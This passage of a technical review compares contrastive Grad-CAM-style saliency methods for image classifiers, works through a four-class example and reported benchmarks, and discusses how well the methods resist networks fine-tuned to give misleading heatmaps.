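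Eriksson and colleagues also explained probabilities with gradient-weighted attention rollout, a method for image transformers. It multiplies each layer's attention values by their gradients, then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Because each matrix depends on the gradient, their product isn't linear in the gradient, so these maps aren't weighted differences of class maps, although the paper presents them as contrastive.

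Methods that evaluate the network at several inputs fail on both counts, because the factor and the weights change from one input to the next. Wang and Wang include integrated gradients among the methods their scheme covers, citing a proof that integrated gradients equal gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms when the reference input is zero. The proof applies to logits, which double when the input doubles, but not to probabilities, which don't scale in proportion to the input.

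The four-class example is such a network, and the two methods disagree about its log-odds. At a fraction L of the way from the empty picture to the actual one, every logit is L times its final value, and the competitors' weights are those of B_L. Integrated gradients therefore averages the attributions over L from 0 to 1, which gives (1.33, 1.11, −0.67) and ranks the body first. These attributions sum to 1.77, the log-odds of the actual picture minus those of the empty one, where every class has a probability of 0.25.

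The table shows the body's attribution divided by the head's for each method and score. The last row uses the second-order approximation to Shapley values from Cai's ShapleyCAM, which takes the gradient and subtracts half the product of the second derivatives and the activations. Here the three features are used as the activations.

| Method | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
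| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| Shapley values | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Second-order approximation | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Every method except the first ranks the body above the head. The body's credit comes mainly from separating A from C, and C has a larger share along the path of integrated gradients than in the actual picture. Shapley values also include pictures with the head but not the body, where C is a stronger competitor than B. The second-order approximation partly accounts for this by using how the weights are changing at the actual picture.

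The three scores differ less in this example, but the differences can be visible in practice. Lerma and Lucas compared the probability with the log-probability on a photograph. The maps were nearly the same for Grad-CAM, as the identity implies, but differed for RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients along a path. The two scores' gradients differ by a factor of p_t, so the log-probability gives more weight to the early part of the path, where the target is still unlikely. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that path methods did better on logits than on probabilities in its tests.

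*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) departs from the identity by setting negative gradients to zero before averaging them and by weighting each position by a ratio of second and third derivatives of the score. Its standard version uses exp(z_t) as the score and ignores the competitors. The paper also derives a version for the softmax, whose first derivative contains the familiar bracket. The second and third derivatives contain additional terms for how the probabilities change, so the position weights differ between the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds.

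The higher derivatives may matter less than the clipping. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) compared Grad-CAM++ with a version of Grad-CAM whose only change is to clip negative gradients. The two performed almost identically, especially on probabilities. If the position weights make little difference, the three scores should still give nearly the same map, but that map won't be a weighted difference of class maps.

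Grad-CAM++ software usually replaces the second and third derivatives with powers of the gradient, which is only an approximation for the log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM++. The replacement is exact for the exponential of a score that is locally linear in the activations. In a ReLU network, logits are locally linear, and so are the mean and max contrasts, except where competitors tie for the maximum. The log-sum-exp contrast is nonlinear wherever the competitors' gradients differ.

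## Subtracting a group of similar classes

The mean contrast includes many irrelevant classes, while the max contrast uses only the runner-up, which may be one of several near-synonyms. A compromise is to subtract an aggregate of a few similar classes. In the four-class example, D is very unlikely, so B and C are a sensible group. Their contributions average (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), and subtracting this average from A's row gives (1.5, 0.5, −0.5).

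Softmax weights are also larger for likely competitors, without requiring a list of them. But a competitor can be likely because it describes a different object in the picture, which makes it barely relevant to the choice between labels for the target object.

### Confusion clusters

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of two musical instruments. ResNet-50 gave the picture probabilities of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Cello and violin compete as labels for one instrument, and the remaining three compete for the second. Xie and colleagues call such groups confusion clusters.

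They first tried to find clusters by checking whether the heatmaps of two classes overlapped, but no single threshold suited every picture. Their method instead looks for classes that the network often ranks highly together:

1. Run the classifier on the training images and list the top classes for each image.
2. Fit a hierarchical latent tree, a statistical model developed to find words that occur in the same documents, which puts labels that often share a list on the same branch.
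3. For a new image, take the top five classes, or fewer if these already hold 95% of the probability, and group those that share a lowest-level branch.

The clusters don't always match human categories. Screwdriver and syringe are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-based hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes, but close in the tree because the network confuses them. Computer mouse and keyboard share a branch because they tend to appear in the same photographs.

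Xie and colleagues treat a cluster as a single class whose logit is the log-sum-exp of its members' logits, so its probability is the sum of theirs. If H is the saliency map of a class or cluster, the two stages are:

- **Between clusters:** ReLU[H(cluster) − H(all other clusters)]
- **Within a cluster:** ReLU[H(class) − H(rest of its cluster)], kept only where the between-cluster map is positive

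The between-cluster maps located the cello and the violin. The within-cluster map for the cello highlighted the bottom of its body, and the one for the violin highlighted the middle of its strings.

A one-stage contrast subtracts a map of all the other top classes from the cello's map. In the example, violin has only 14% of these classes' combined probability, and the guitars and banjo have the other 86%. If Grad-CAM explains the log-sum-exp of their logits, the gradient weights each class by its share. The result mostly separates one instrument from the other and explains little about why the network preferred cello to violin. The weighted contrast has the same problem. The two-stage method instead gives violin all the weight in the second comparison.

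To test the maps, Xie and colleagues deleted each map's most salient pixels and tracked the score p_c(1 − p_r), where p_c is the probability of the class and p_r is the probability of the rest of its cluster. They used two measures. The first is the area under this score's curve, where a smaller area is better. The second is the total fall in the score, reduced if the map marks more than 5% of the pixels as salient. The table gives averages over 10,000 ImageNet images for ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM and with RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and records the class's score.

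| Method | Area (×0.001), Grad-CAM | Area (×0.001), RISE | Fall (×0.01), Grad-CAM | Fall (×0.01), RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 7.54 | 5.18 | 6.84 | 8.19 |
| One stage, subtracting maps | 7.19 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| One stage, multiplying by an inverted map | 7.68 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| Two stages | 5.78 | 4.08 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

The four methods ranked in the same order on GoogleNet. However, the test compares each class with the rest of its cluster, as the two-stage method does. The test shows that contrasting the right classes helps, but not that these clusters group the right classes.

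Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also criticise both measures in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* because they count only pixels with at least half the map's maximum value, which makes them unstable for maps without many zeros. The product is also a problem. In the cello example, 1 − p_r starts at about 0.98, so the score at first mostly measures the probability of cello. Elisha and colleagues prefer the difference between two probabilities.

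Xie and colleagues also asked 120 students to match two heatmaps with two labels that the network confused. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Maps shown | Postgraduates in machine learning | First-year undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 45% | 40% |
| One stage, multiplying | 57% | 51% |
| Two stages | 83% | 75% |

The students clearly benefited from the two-stage maps, but the study doesn't isolate the benefit of clustering. It left out the one-stage method that subtracts maps, partly because the two methods are the same when a picture has only one cluster. For such pictures, the study compares subtraction with multiplication.

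### An adjustable strength

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) keep the Grad-CAM procedure but explain the score

z_t − γ z_s

where s is a class similar to the target and γ sets the strength of the comparison. With several similar classes, they average the feature-map weights before the final ReLU, which amounts to subtracting γ times the mean of the similar classes' logits. By default they use three classes and γ = 0.6.

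At γ = 0 the map is ordinary Grad-CAM and tends to cover the whole object. As γ increases, the map narrows to details. For a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM highlighted the blue body, which is also evidence for the similar grandala, while Finer-CAM highlighted the wings. The method also works with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. For the text "red epaulets", CLIP's Grad-CAM map was weak, but subtracting the score for "bird" located the patches on the bird's wings.

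Rewriting the score shows what γ does:

z_t − γ z_s = (1 − γ) z_t + γ (z_t − z_s)

The default is therefore 40% raw logit and 60% contrast, so 40% of any shared shift remains. In the four-class example, comparing A with B at γ = 0.6 gives (1.2, 2, −0.6). Adding 4 background points to every class changes the background's attribution from −0.6 to 1.0.

Elisha and colleagues subtract too much of the shift because they use the sum of the group's scores, whereas Finer-CAM subtracts too little. Summing makes sense for probabilities, since the sum is the group's probability, but their example code for Grad-CAM uses logits. Contrasting the logit for sports car with the summed logits of nine other kinds of car would subtract a shared shift nine times. They found much lower scores for contrasts with a group than for contrasts with one class (4.52 against 22.64 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet),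 and suggest that many similar classes dilute the evidence. But the gap doesn't establish this, because only the formula for the group score averages over the competitors and halves the total.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated Finer-CAM by masking the 5% of pixels with the highest heatmap values. They measured the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. Finer-CAM increased the relative drop in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered two image networks, three heatmap methods and five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. Most gains were modest. For Grad-CAM on 200 bird species, for example, the relative drop rose from 0.101 to 0.112.

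On a set of 525 bird species, they also varied the classes subtracted:

| Class subtracted | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.174 |
| Second prediction | 0.198 |
| Third prediction | 0.178 |
| Fourth prediction | 0.174 |
| Average over three similar classes | 0.192 |

The second prediction has an advantage here because the relative drop compares the target with a single close competitor. A fairer test of the group would measure the target's lead over all three classes. The average had the best result when Zhang and colleagues progressively deleted pixels and measured only the target's probability, with an area of 0.076 compared with 0.079 without a contrast. But their supplement gives 0.080 for what appears to be the same setting, so this advantage is uncertain.

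### Projection instead of subtraction

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, remove the shared evidence by projection. They choose the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set and average the gradients of those classes' logits. Let u be the target's gradient and v this average. CASE then removes the part of u that points along v:

u' = u − λv, where λ = (u · v) / (v · v)

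A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The heatmap multiplies u' by the activations and sets negative values to zero.

CASE therefore also subtracts a multiple of the average gradient, but it computes the strength λ from the gradients. With B and C as the contrast classes in the four-class example, u is (3, 2, 0) and v is (1.5, 1.5, 0.5). Dividing u · v, which is 7.5, by v · v, which is 4.75, gives a λ of about 1.58. The table compares three ways of removing the group's evidence, before and after the background adds 4 points to every class.

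| Method | Strength | Original attributions | Strength after the shift | Attributions after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of B and C | 1 | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Finer-CAM | 0.6 | (2.1, 1.1, −0.3) | 0.6 | (2.1, 1.1, 1.3) |
| CASE | 1.58 | (0.63, −0.37, −0.79) | 1.03 | (1.45, 0.45, −0.64) |

The shift doesn't affect ordinary subtraction, but it changes the CASE attributions and even flips the sign of the head's attribution. The head adds 2 points to A and an average of 1.5 to B and C, so it raises A relative to the group. But in the original network, CASE gives the head a negative attribution because the method subtracts 1.58 times the group's average.

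Projection also ignores how strongly the competitors respond. Suppose a single competitor has the contributions (1.5, 1, 0), half of A's. Subtraction leaves (1.5, 1, 0), which explains A's lead of 2.5 points. Projection leaves nothing, because the two gradients point in the same direction. It also leaves nothing if they point in opposite directions, as they do in a two-class network whose logits always sum to zero.

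Williamson and colleagues checked for this failure in 4,774 maps from four networks. In every map, the remaining gradient was at least 0.01% of the original length. This rules out almost total cancellation in their tests, but a map that kept only 1% of the gradient would also have passed.

The CASE paper's main test compares the maps for the network's two most probable classes. A method passes if the top 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlap by significantly less than half. CASE passed on all four ImageNet networks. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and it failed on that network when the activations came from a different layer. Score-CAM passed on every network except VGG-19.

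However, maps can differ without being correct, since two random maps would overlap by only about 5% and pass easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell.

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.206 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
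| VGG-19 | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.147 |

CASE didn't differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network. On VGG-19, Score-CAM and LayerCAM both did significantly better than CASE. LayerCAM weights each position of a feature map by the positive gradient at that position. Williamson and colleagues point out that masking features shared by several classes can reduce the target's probability more than masking the features that distinguish it. A test of whether CASE achieves its purpose would also have to measure the competing classes' probabilities, as the relative drop does.

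### Comparing features with reference examples

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the picture's features with those of a reference group of other examples, without using logits. The paper motivates this with the example of a student who fails a language test despite a good writing mark. If the classifier is more sensitive to writing than to reading, a gradient method would select writing as the main reason for the failure. Comparing the student with those who passed points to poor reading instead.

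The method averages each feature map over its cells to get a vector z for the picture, and does the same for every reference example. If μ is the mean of the reference vectors and S measures how they vary around it, the feature-map weights are

w = (S + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here λ is a small regularisation constant that keeps the inverse stable, and I is the identity matrix. A feature gets a large weight if the picture differs from the references on that feature and the references vary little on it. For example, if the picture is 2 units above the mean on two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 4, their weights are about 2 and 0.5.

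A shift shared by all the logits has no effect on the map, since the formula contains no logits. The method also works with networks that have no classes, such as those trained on unlabelled pictures. The reference group can come from the picture's own class. Li and colleagues compared misclassified handwritten zeros with other zeros, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray strokes.

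DiffCAM can highlight differences that the classifier doesn't use. Even a feature with zero weight in the last layer can dominate the map. When Li and colleagues masked the highlighted pixels in 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DiffCAM performed about as well as other heatmap methods. This suggests that the highlighted differences often matter to the prediction.

DiffCAM also located objects well. On ResNet-50, its overlap with the object's box was 0.534, against 0.528 for Grad-CAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM. On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues measured how well the maps ranked pixels inside the marked areas of possible pneumonia above those outside, and DiffCAM scored 0.492 against Grad-CAM's 0.467. They avoided scoring maps by the share of their total value inside the box, because this favours maps concentrated on a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues used that measure for Finer-CAM, whose score on the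 200 bird species rose from 0.582 to 0.629. A map of one wing can score well on it without covering the bird, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that contrasts are worse at locating whole objects.

### Choosing the group

| Method | Group | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage contrast | Top classes on the same branch of the tree | Number of top classes, level at which to cut the tree |
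| Finer-CAM | Three similar classes | Number of classes, strength γ |
| CASE | Three classes most often confused with the target | Number of classes |
| DiffCAM | On ImageNet, the 100 class averages closest to the picture's features | Reference group, regularisation λ |

CASE uses the same group for every picture of a class, so it can miss a competitor that is likely only in an unusual picture. It also chooses the group from the network's mistakes, which are few when the network is accurate. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the network gets 90% of a class right, CASE has only five mistakes from which to choose three competitors. The two-stage method restricts its clusters to the top classes for each picture, but it can still put two close competitors in different clusters if the network rarely ranked them together in training.

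Omitting a close competitor from the group can reverse an attribution. In the four-class example, subtracting a group that contains only C gives the head a negative attribution for A. Groups based on meaning have the same risk, since a WordNet group for screwdriver would omit syringe.

Including irrelevant classes in the group makes the map less specific. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and conclude that Finer-CAM works best when the reference class is one that could really be mistaken visually for the target. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that subtracting the fourth prediction did no better than ordinary Grad-CAM.

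An irrelevant class can do more harm with projection. If D is the only contrast class, λ is −1, so CASE adds D's contributions instead of subtracting them. The result is (3, 1, 1), in which the background appears to support A even though it adds nothing to A and one point to D. Subtraction gives (3, 3, −1).

The size of the group seems to matter less in CASE. Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 contrast classes and found little difference in the overlap between maps or the fall in probability. DiffCAM may be more sensitive to size because of the matrix S. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer, but 100 reference vectors can vary in at most 99 independent directions. If S is computed only from these vectors, a very small λ gives enormous weight to the directions in which they don't vary, while a very large λ reduces the method to subtracting the mean features.

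## How far the choice changes the heatmap

In ordinary image classifiers, subtracting the mean of the other classes' logits leaves a Grad-CAM map almost unchanged, while subtracting the highest of those logits often changes it a lot. Piland and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet, then trained the same networks to give misleading heatmaps and measured how much each kind of map changed.

### Ordinary ImageNet networks

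The first test used 5,000 validation images, five from each class. For each image, Piland and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map and one contrastive map per baseline, scaled every map from 0 to 1, and took the mean squared difference between each contrastive map and the Grad-CAM map. An early version of their paper tested only DenseNet-121, but the version they presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026 covers four networks.

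| Contrast baseline | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.006 |

The max contrast gives a mean squared difference of 0.085, so it typically moves a pixel by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two maps of independent random values on that scale would have a mean squared difference of 0.167, only about twice as large. The mean contrast typically moves a pixel by less than 0.032.

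The squared differences vary widely across images. For the log-sum-exp, their standard deviation is larger than their average on all four networks. Since they can't be negative, this suggests that most maps change little and a minority change a lot.

Two baselines can give different maps only if the competitors' own maps differ. Let E_s be the map of competitor s before clipping, and let the baselines give it the weights v_s and w_s, each set adding up to 1. The two contrastive maps then differ by

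Σ_(s≠t) (w_s − v_s) E_s

which is zero if the weights agree or if all the competitors have the same map. The weights of the log-sum-exp are the competitors' softmax shares, so its small difference on ConvNeXt may mean that this network divides the remaining probability more evenly. Piland and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would settle this.

Developers normally train ConvNeXt with a variant of Adam, the optimiser that lets the average logit of language models drift. The result for the mean on this network suggests that little of any such drift reached the heatmaps, although scaling each map from 0 to 1 can hide a drift that adds the same amount to every cell.

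Under Grad-CAM++, the mean again differs from the original by less than 0.001. On the first three networks, the maximum differs by 0.003 to 0.007 and the log-sum-exp by 0.002 to 0.005, less than a tenth of the differences under Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so each heatmap is a sum of feature maps with positive weights. Such sums tend to highlight wherever the network is active, whichever class they explain. On ConvNeXt, whose last feature maps contain negative values, the differences are slightly larger than under Grad-CAM, at 0.036 for the maximum and 0.008 for the log-sum-exp.

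Piland and colleagues also trained DenseNet-121 to recognise attempts to fool an iris scanner. The seven classes are real irises and six kinds of fake or altered ones, such as printed photographs and patterned contact lenses. For this model, the three contrastive maps and the Grad-CAM map looked alike.

Their theory only partly explains this. They argue that the logits of a seven-class network lie close together, which makes the log-sum-exp weights nearly equal. But the maximum still puts all its weight on one class, so it can match the mean only if the competitors' maps resemble each other. Training may have encouraged this resemblance, since even the ordinary iris networks had an extra penalty that pulled the true class's map towards regions that people had marked.

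### Photographs of birds

The example heatmaps are consistent with these measurements. Wang and Wang show four bird photographs, each with maps for the three most probable species. They draw Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, so the maps include negative regions. The mean-contrast maps still look almost the same as the originals, so the ReLU's removal of negative values can't be the only reason they match.

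As in the four-class example, the max contrasts for the top two species are opposites. The third species' map compares it with the first, so the three maps contain only two separate comparisons. The weighted contrasts for the top two species are nearly opposite when those two have most of the probability, but they also include the third species.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own bird classifier, choosing photographs at random from those in which the third most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They describe the mean and original maps as extremely similar, and again found opposite max contrasts for the top two species. In one photograph, the weighted map for the most probable species concentrated on a few spots in the background. They suggest that the network may have used something other than the bird, but didn't test this by changing those spots.

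Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce Wang and Wang's finding that non-contrastive maps are mostly positive. In every photograph they selected for comparing the original and weighted maps, the original Grad-CAM map had more negative than positive area. They suspect that the two groups drew the maps differently, but they couldn't check because Wang and Wang's paper doesn't describe the procedure.

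Both groups chose photographs in which several species had a substantial probability. Eriksson and colleagues saw no difference between weighted and original maps when the second most likely class had almost no probability. The bird photographs therefore show how large the effect of weighting can be, while the ImageNet averages better indicate its usual size.

The two groups agree that the mean contrast resembles Grad-CAM but draw opposite conclusions. Wang and Wang consider the resemblance a failure, because a contrast that leaves the heatmap unchanged doesn't reveal what separates one species from another. Piland and colleagues count it as fidelity, and recommend the mean contrast as a replacement for Grad-CAM that gives the same maps on ordinary networks.

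Resemblance to Grad-CAM can't show that a map is correct, since Grad-CAM itself would get a perfect score. It is also an odd standard for Piland and colleagues, who argue that explaining a single logit misrepresents how a softmax classifier decides. The mean contrast suits someone who is satisfied with Grad-CAM but wants protection against a large shift shared by all the logits. To explain why the network preferred an ani to a crow, a map has to differ from Grad-CAM's.

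### Networks trained to mislead

The protection matters because developers can train a network to give misleading heatmaps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) introduced this kind of manipulation in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They give the example of a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex, and who hides this from a regulator by changing the explanations instead of fixing the model. They fine-tuned image networks with a penalty on the heatmaps added to the usual loss. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 percentage points and made the heatmaps misleading across the whole validation set. Training against one attribution method often made the heatmaps from other methods misleading too.

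Piland and colleagues' version of the target map sets 28 of its 49 cells, all near the edges, to 1 and the rest to 0. They chose 28 so that the map's entropy, log 28 or about 3.33, would match that of maps from networks trained with human annotations, making the misleading map about as spread out as a genuine one.

On the iris task, networks trained towards the edges were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for those trained with human annotations. The edge-trained networks' Grad-CAM maps highlighted the edges, while all three contrastive maps highlighted similar features of the eye. For ImageNet, the table adds five methods to the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM and the mean contrast. The figures are again mean squared differences between the maps before and after fine-tuning. The three contrasts in the upper rows use Grad-CAM.

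| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Mean contrast | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Max contrast | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Log-sum-exp contrast | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ with mean contrast | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

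To see what a contrast can cancel, suppose fine-tuning changes the unclipped map of each class k by M + D_k, where M is the same for every class. If the competitors' weights w_s stay the same and add up to 1, the contrastive map changes by

D_t − Σ_(s≠t) w_s D_s

M disappears, however large it is, but differences between the D_k remain. Suppose that, in the four-class example, fine-tuning adds 4 points to the background's attribution for every class's logit, and 1 more for A's. The background's attribution then rises from 0 to 5 for A's logit, but only from −1 to 0 for the contrast with B.

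This kind of training is likely to produce a large M. The penalty acts on the true class of each picture, and every class is the true class of some pictures. For all 1,000 classes, the penalty therefore favors more weight on features that are active at the edges. If those features are active in most pictures, they raise all the logits together, which the cross-entropy loss does not penalize.

Fine-tuning can also change the feature maps. EigenCAM gives some indication of how much, because it shows their main pattern and ignores the logits. Its map moved on every network, and most on ConvNeXt. The mean contrast also moved as far as Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt. Those two maps had matched before fine-tuning, so a large shift shared across the logits would probably have made them move by different amounts. The manipulation of ConvNeXt therefore seems to have worked mainly through the features, leaving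 little for a contrast to cancel.

The max and log-sum-exp contrasts remove M as completely as the mean does, yet on DenseNet their heatmaps moved slightly further than Grad-CAM's. Their weights depend on the logits, so fine-tuning can change the runner-up and with it the whole comparison. Scaling may add to the effect by enlarging small differences between similar classes. Piland and colleagues don't report how often the runner-up changed.

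Grad-CAM++ was already more stable than Grad-CAM on the first three networks. Adding the mean contrast changed its score by 0.011 at most, so most of the combination's stability came from Grad-CAM++. Stability alone doesn't make a heatmap good, because a heatmap that was the same for every network would have a perfect score. The comparison also lacks networks fine-tuned for one epoch without the misleading penalty, which would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the maps.

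A discrepancy in the results makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt average each feature map before their final layers, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM should therefore produce the same heatmap after scaling. HiResCAM and XGradCAM have identical scores on these networks, but Grad-CAM's are 0.015 to 0.028 higher. This difference must come from something other than the methods' definitions, perhaps the layer or the software. On ConvNeXt, HiResCAM scored 0.083 without any contrast, about the same as the max and log-sum-exp contrasts, so the apparent advantage of those contrasts over Grad-CAM on that network may not come from the contrast.

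### Attacks on the contrast itself

The fine-tuning by Piland and colleagues penalises only the map of the true class, as does the method of Heo and colleagues that it follows. These experiments therefore test contrastive maps only against an attack designed for the true-class map.

Heo and colleagues describe a second manipulation, which taking a contrast would not undo. They trained networks to swap the heatmaps of two classes, African elephant and fire engine, in pictures containing both. If the swap is complete, E_1 − E_2 becomes E_2 − E_1, so the contrast changes sign in every cell. The two maps change by opposite amounts, so subtracting one from the other cancels none of the change. Piland and colleagues tested only the kind of manipulation that draws every map towards the same region.

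The gaps between logits stay unchanged only when all the logits rise equally. Piland and colleagues incorrectly state that raising any single logit also leaves the gaps unchanged, and they give this as the reason their maps resist attacks. If the background adds 4 points to A alone, the contrast with B changes from (0, 2, −1) to (0, 2, 3), the same 4-point gain as in the raw logit's attribution.

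Training can also change contrastive maps directly. Setpal and Liu penalised the background cells of differences between class maps to make the network rely less on backgrounds. On ImageNet images with replaced backgrounds, the background's share of the map fell from 31.8% to 14.9%, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell slightly, from 82.9% to 81.9%. But someone could use a similar penalty to steer the differences towards a misleading region.

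The mathematics leaves room for this. For a network with a linear last layer and no constant terms, Setpal and Liu show that the differences between HiResCAM maps determine the probability:

p_t = 1 / Σ_k exp(−Σ_cells (E_t − E_k))

The outer sum runs over all classes, including the target, whose difference from itself is zero. The formula uses only the total of each difference map, so moving evidence between its cells doesn't change the probability. Subtracting class maps doesn't remove this freedom. With 49 cells, 48 numbers in each difference map could vary without affecting the prediction for that picture.

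A real network has less freedom, because it must produce the new arrangement from its features and still classify other pictures correctly. But each cell in a late layer responds to a large part of the picture, so a cell at the edge can carry information about an object in the centre. Setpal and Liu prove that a shift shared by all classes does not change contrastive maps, which is weaker than proving that only one contrastive map is compatible with a prediction.

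### Subtracting, clipping and scaling

Even with the same network and baseline, the heatmap depends on the order of three operations: subtracting the competitor, setting negative values to zero and scaling the map to the range 0 to 1. Suppose a three-cell map has values (4, 2, 0) for the target and (4, 2, −4) for a competitor.

| Order | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the original values | 0 | 0 | 4 |
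| Clip each map, then subtract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale each map, then subtract | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The classes differ only in the third cell, which counts against the competitor. Clipping the maps before subtracting them hides this difference. Scaling them first also hides it, and creates a false difference in the second cell, because the two maps have different ranges. DiffGradCAM avoids both errors by subtracting the logits before it computes the map.

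Clipping has a related problem when the class score is not contrasted with other classes. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that subtracting the same amount from a feature's weight for every class can make a positive weight negative. The probabilities stay the same, but the region that the feature highlighted disappears from the clipped map. In the four-class example, subtracting 4 points from the head's attribution for every class changes A's attributions from (3, 2, 0) to (3, −2, 0). Clipping then removes the head from A's map, although the head still contributes 2 to the contrast with B.

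Clipping after the subtraction can also hide differences between methods. The mean contrast for A is (2, 1.33, −0.67), and A's own attributions are (3, 2, 0). Clipping and scaling turn both into (1, 0.67, 0), so their mean squared difference is zero even though the mean contrast gives the background a negative value. The mean squared difference from A's own attributions is 0.07 for the log-sum-exp contrast and 0.37 for the max contrast.

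Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, illustrate that the order of subtraction and scaling matters in binary classification. They subtract the wrong class's original map from the correct class's, then scale the result without clipping. Their examples come from networks trained to highlight the edges of chest X-rays, faces and irises. For the faces, the correct class's map highlighted the chin and hair, while the difference map highlighted the area around the eyes. For an abnormal X-ray, the difference map highlighted a medical device and its wires, which is reasonable evidence for the label because the dataset counts support devices as abnormalities.

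The evidence is only visual, and a region can look plausible even if the network didn't use it. The examples also all come from networks trained to mislead, so they don't show how difference maps compare with ordinary maps in ordinary networks. In theory, the two can look the same. If two classes have opposite weight vectors, their maps are E and −E, and the difference is 2E, which looks identical to E after scaling.

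The maps in these examples differed, so the weight vectors can't have been exact opposites. The misleading penalty could be responsible, because it pulled the maps of both classes towards the edges. The initial weights could also contribute. Gradient descent preserves their average across classes, which is larger when there are only two classes, at about 71% of the length of one weight vector.

Scaling before comparison also weakens one of the training methods in the same paper. The method scales both class maps to the range 0 to 1, then penalises the wrong class's map for differing from 1 minus the correct class's map. If the original maps are E and −E, the scaled maps already sum to 1 at every point, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for E and −0.01E, even though the second map is almost flat.

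This may be why the method had little effect. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, was 0.790 for irises and 0.609 for faces. Training with human annotations of the correct class alone gave 0.786 and 0.602. Matching the difference map to the annotations, with the subtraction before the scaling (the better order), raised the figure for faces to 0.651 but lowered the figure for irises to 0.770.

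Colours can mislead even when the subtraction comes before the scaling. Scaling the difference (−3, −1, 0) to the range 0 to 1 gives (0, 0.67, 1). The last cell favours neither class, but it gets the colour of the strongest evidence. Piland and colleagues also give each map its own colour scale, and warn that the same red can stand for different values in two maps. Eriksson and colleagues avoid showing zero as strong evidence by centring the scale on zero, so that white means no contribution, red is positive and blue is negative. Comparing the strength of two maps also requires the same range of values for both.

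## Which choice finds the features that move the prediction

When heatmaps differ, researchers test which one is right by changing the parts of the input that each highlights and measuring the effect on the output. They could reasonably measure the target's logit, its probability or its lead over the runner-up, but each measure favours a different map.

### Nudging every pixel

Wang and Wang compared the gradients of the raw logit and of the mean, max and weighted contrasts on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They raised each pixel value slightly where the gradient was positive and lowered it slightly where the gradient was negative, in 1, 2 or 10 steps. They recorded how the target's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy changed for nine convolutional networks.

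The changes in probability and accuracy matched each other, but the change in the logit matched neither. The weighted contrast gave the highest probability and accuracy in every setting. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment, the max and weighted contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the original gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. Some of their numbers differ from those in the first experiment, which they attribute to newer versions of the pretrained networks.

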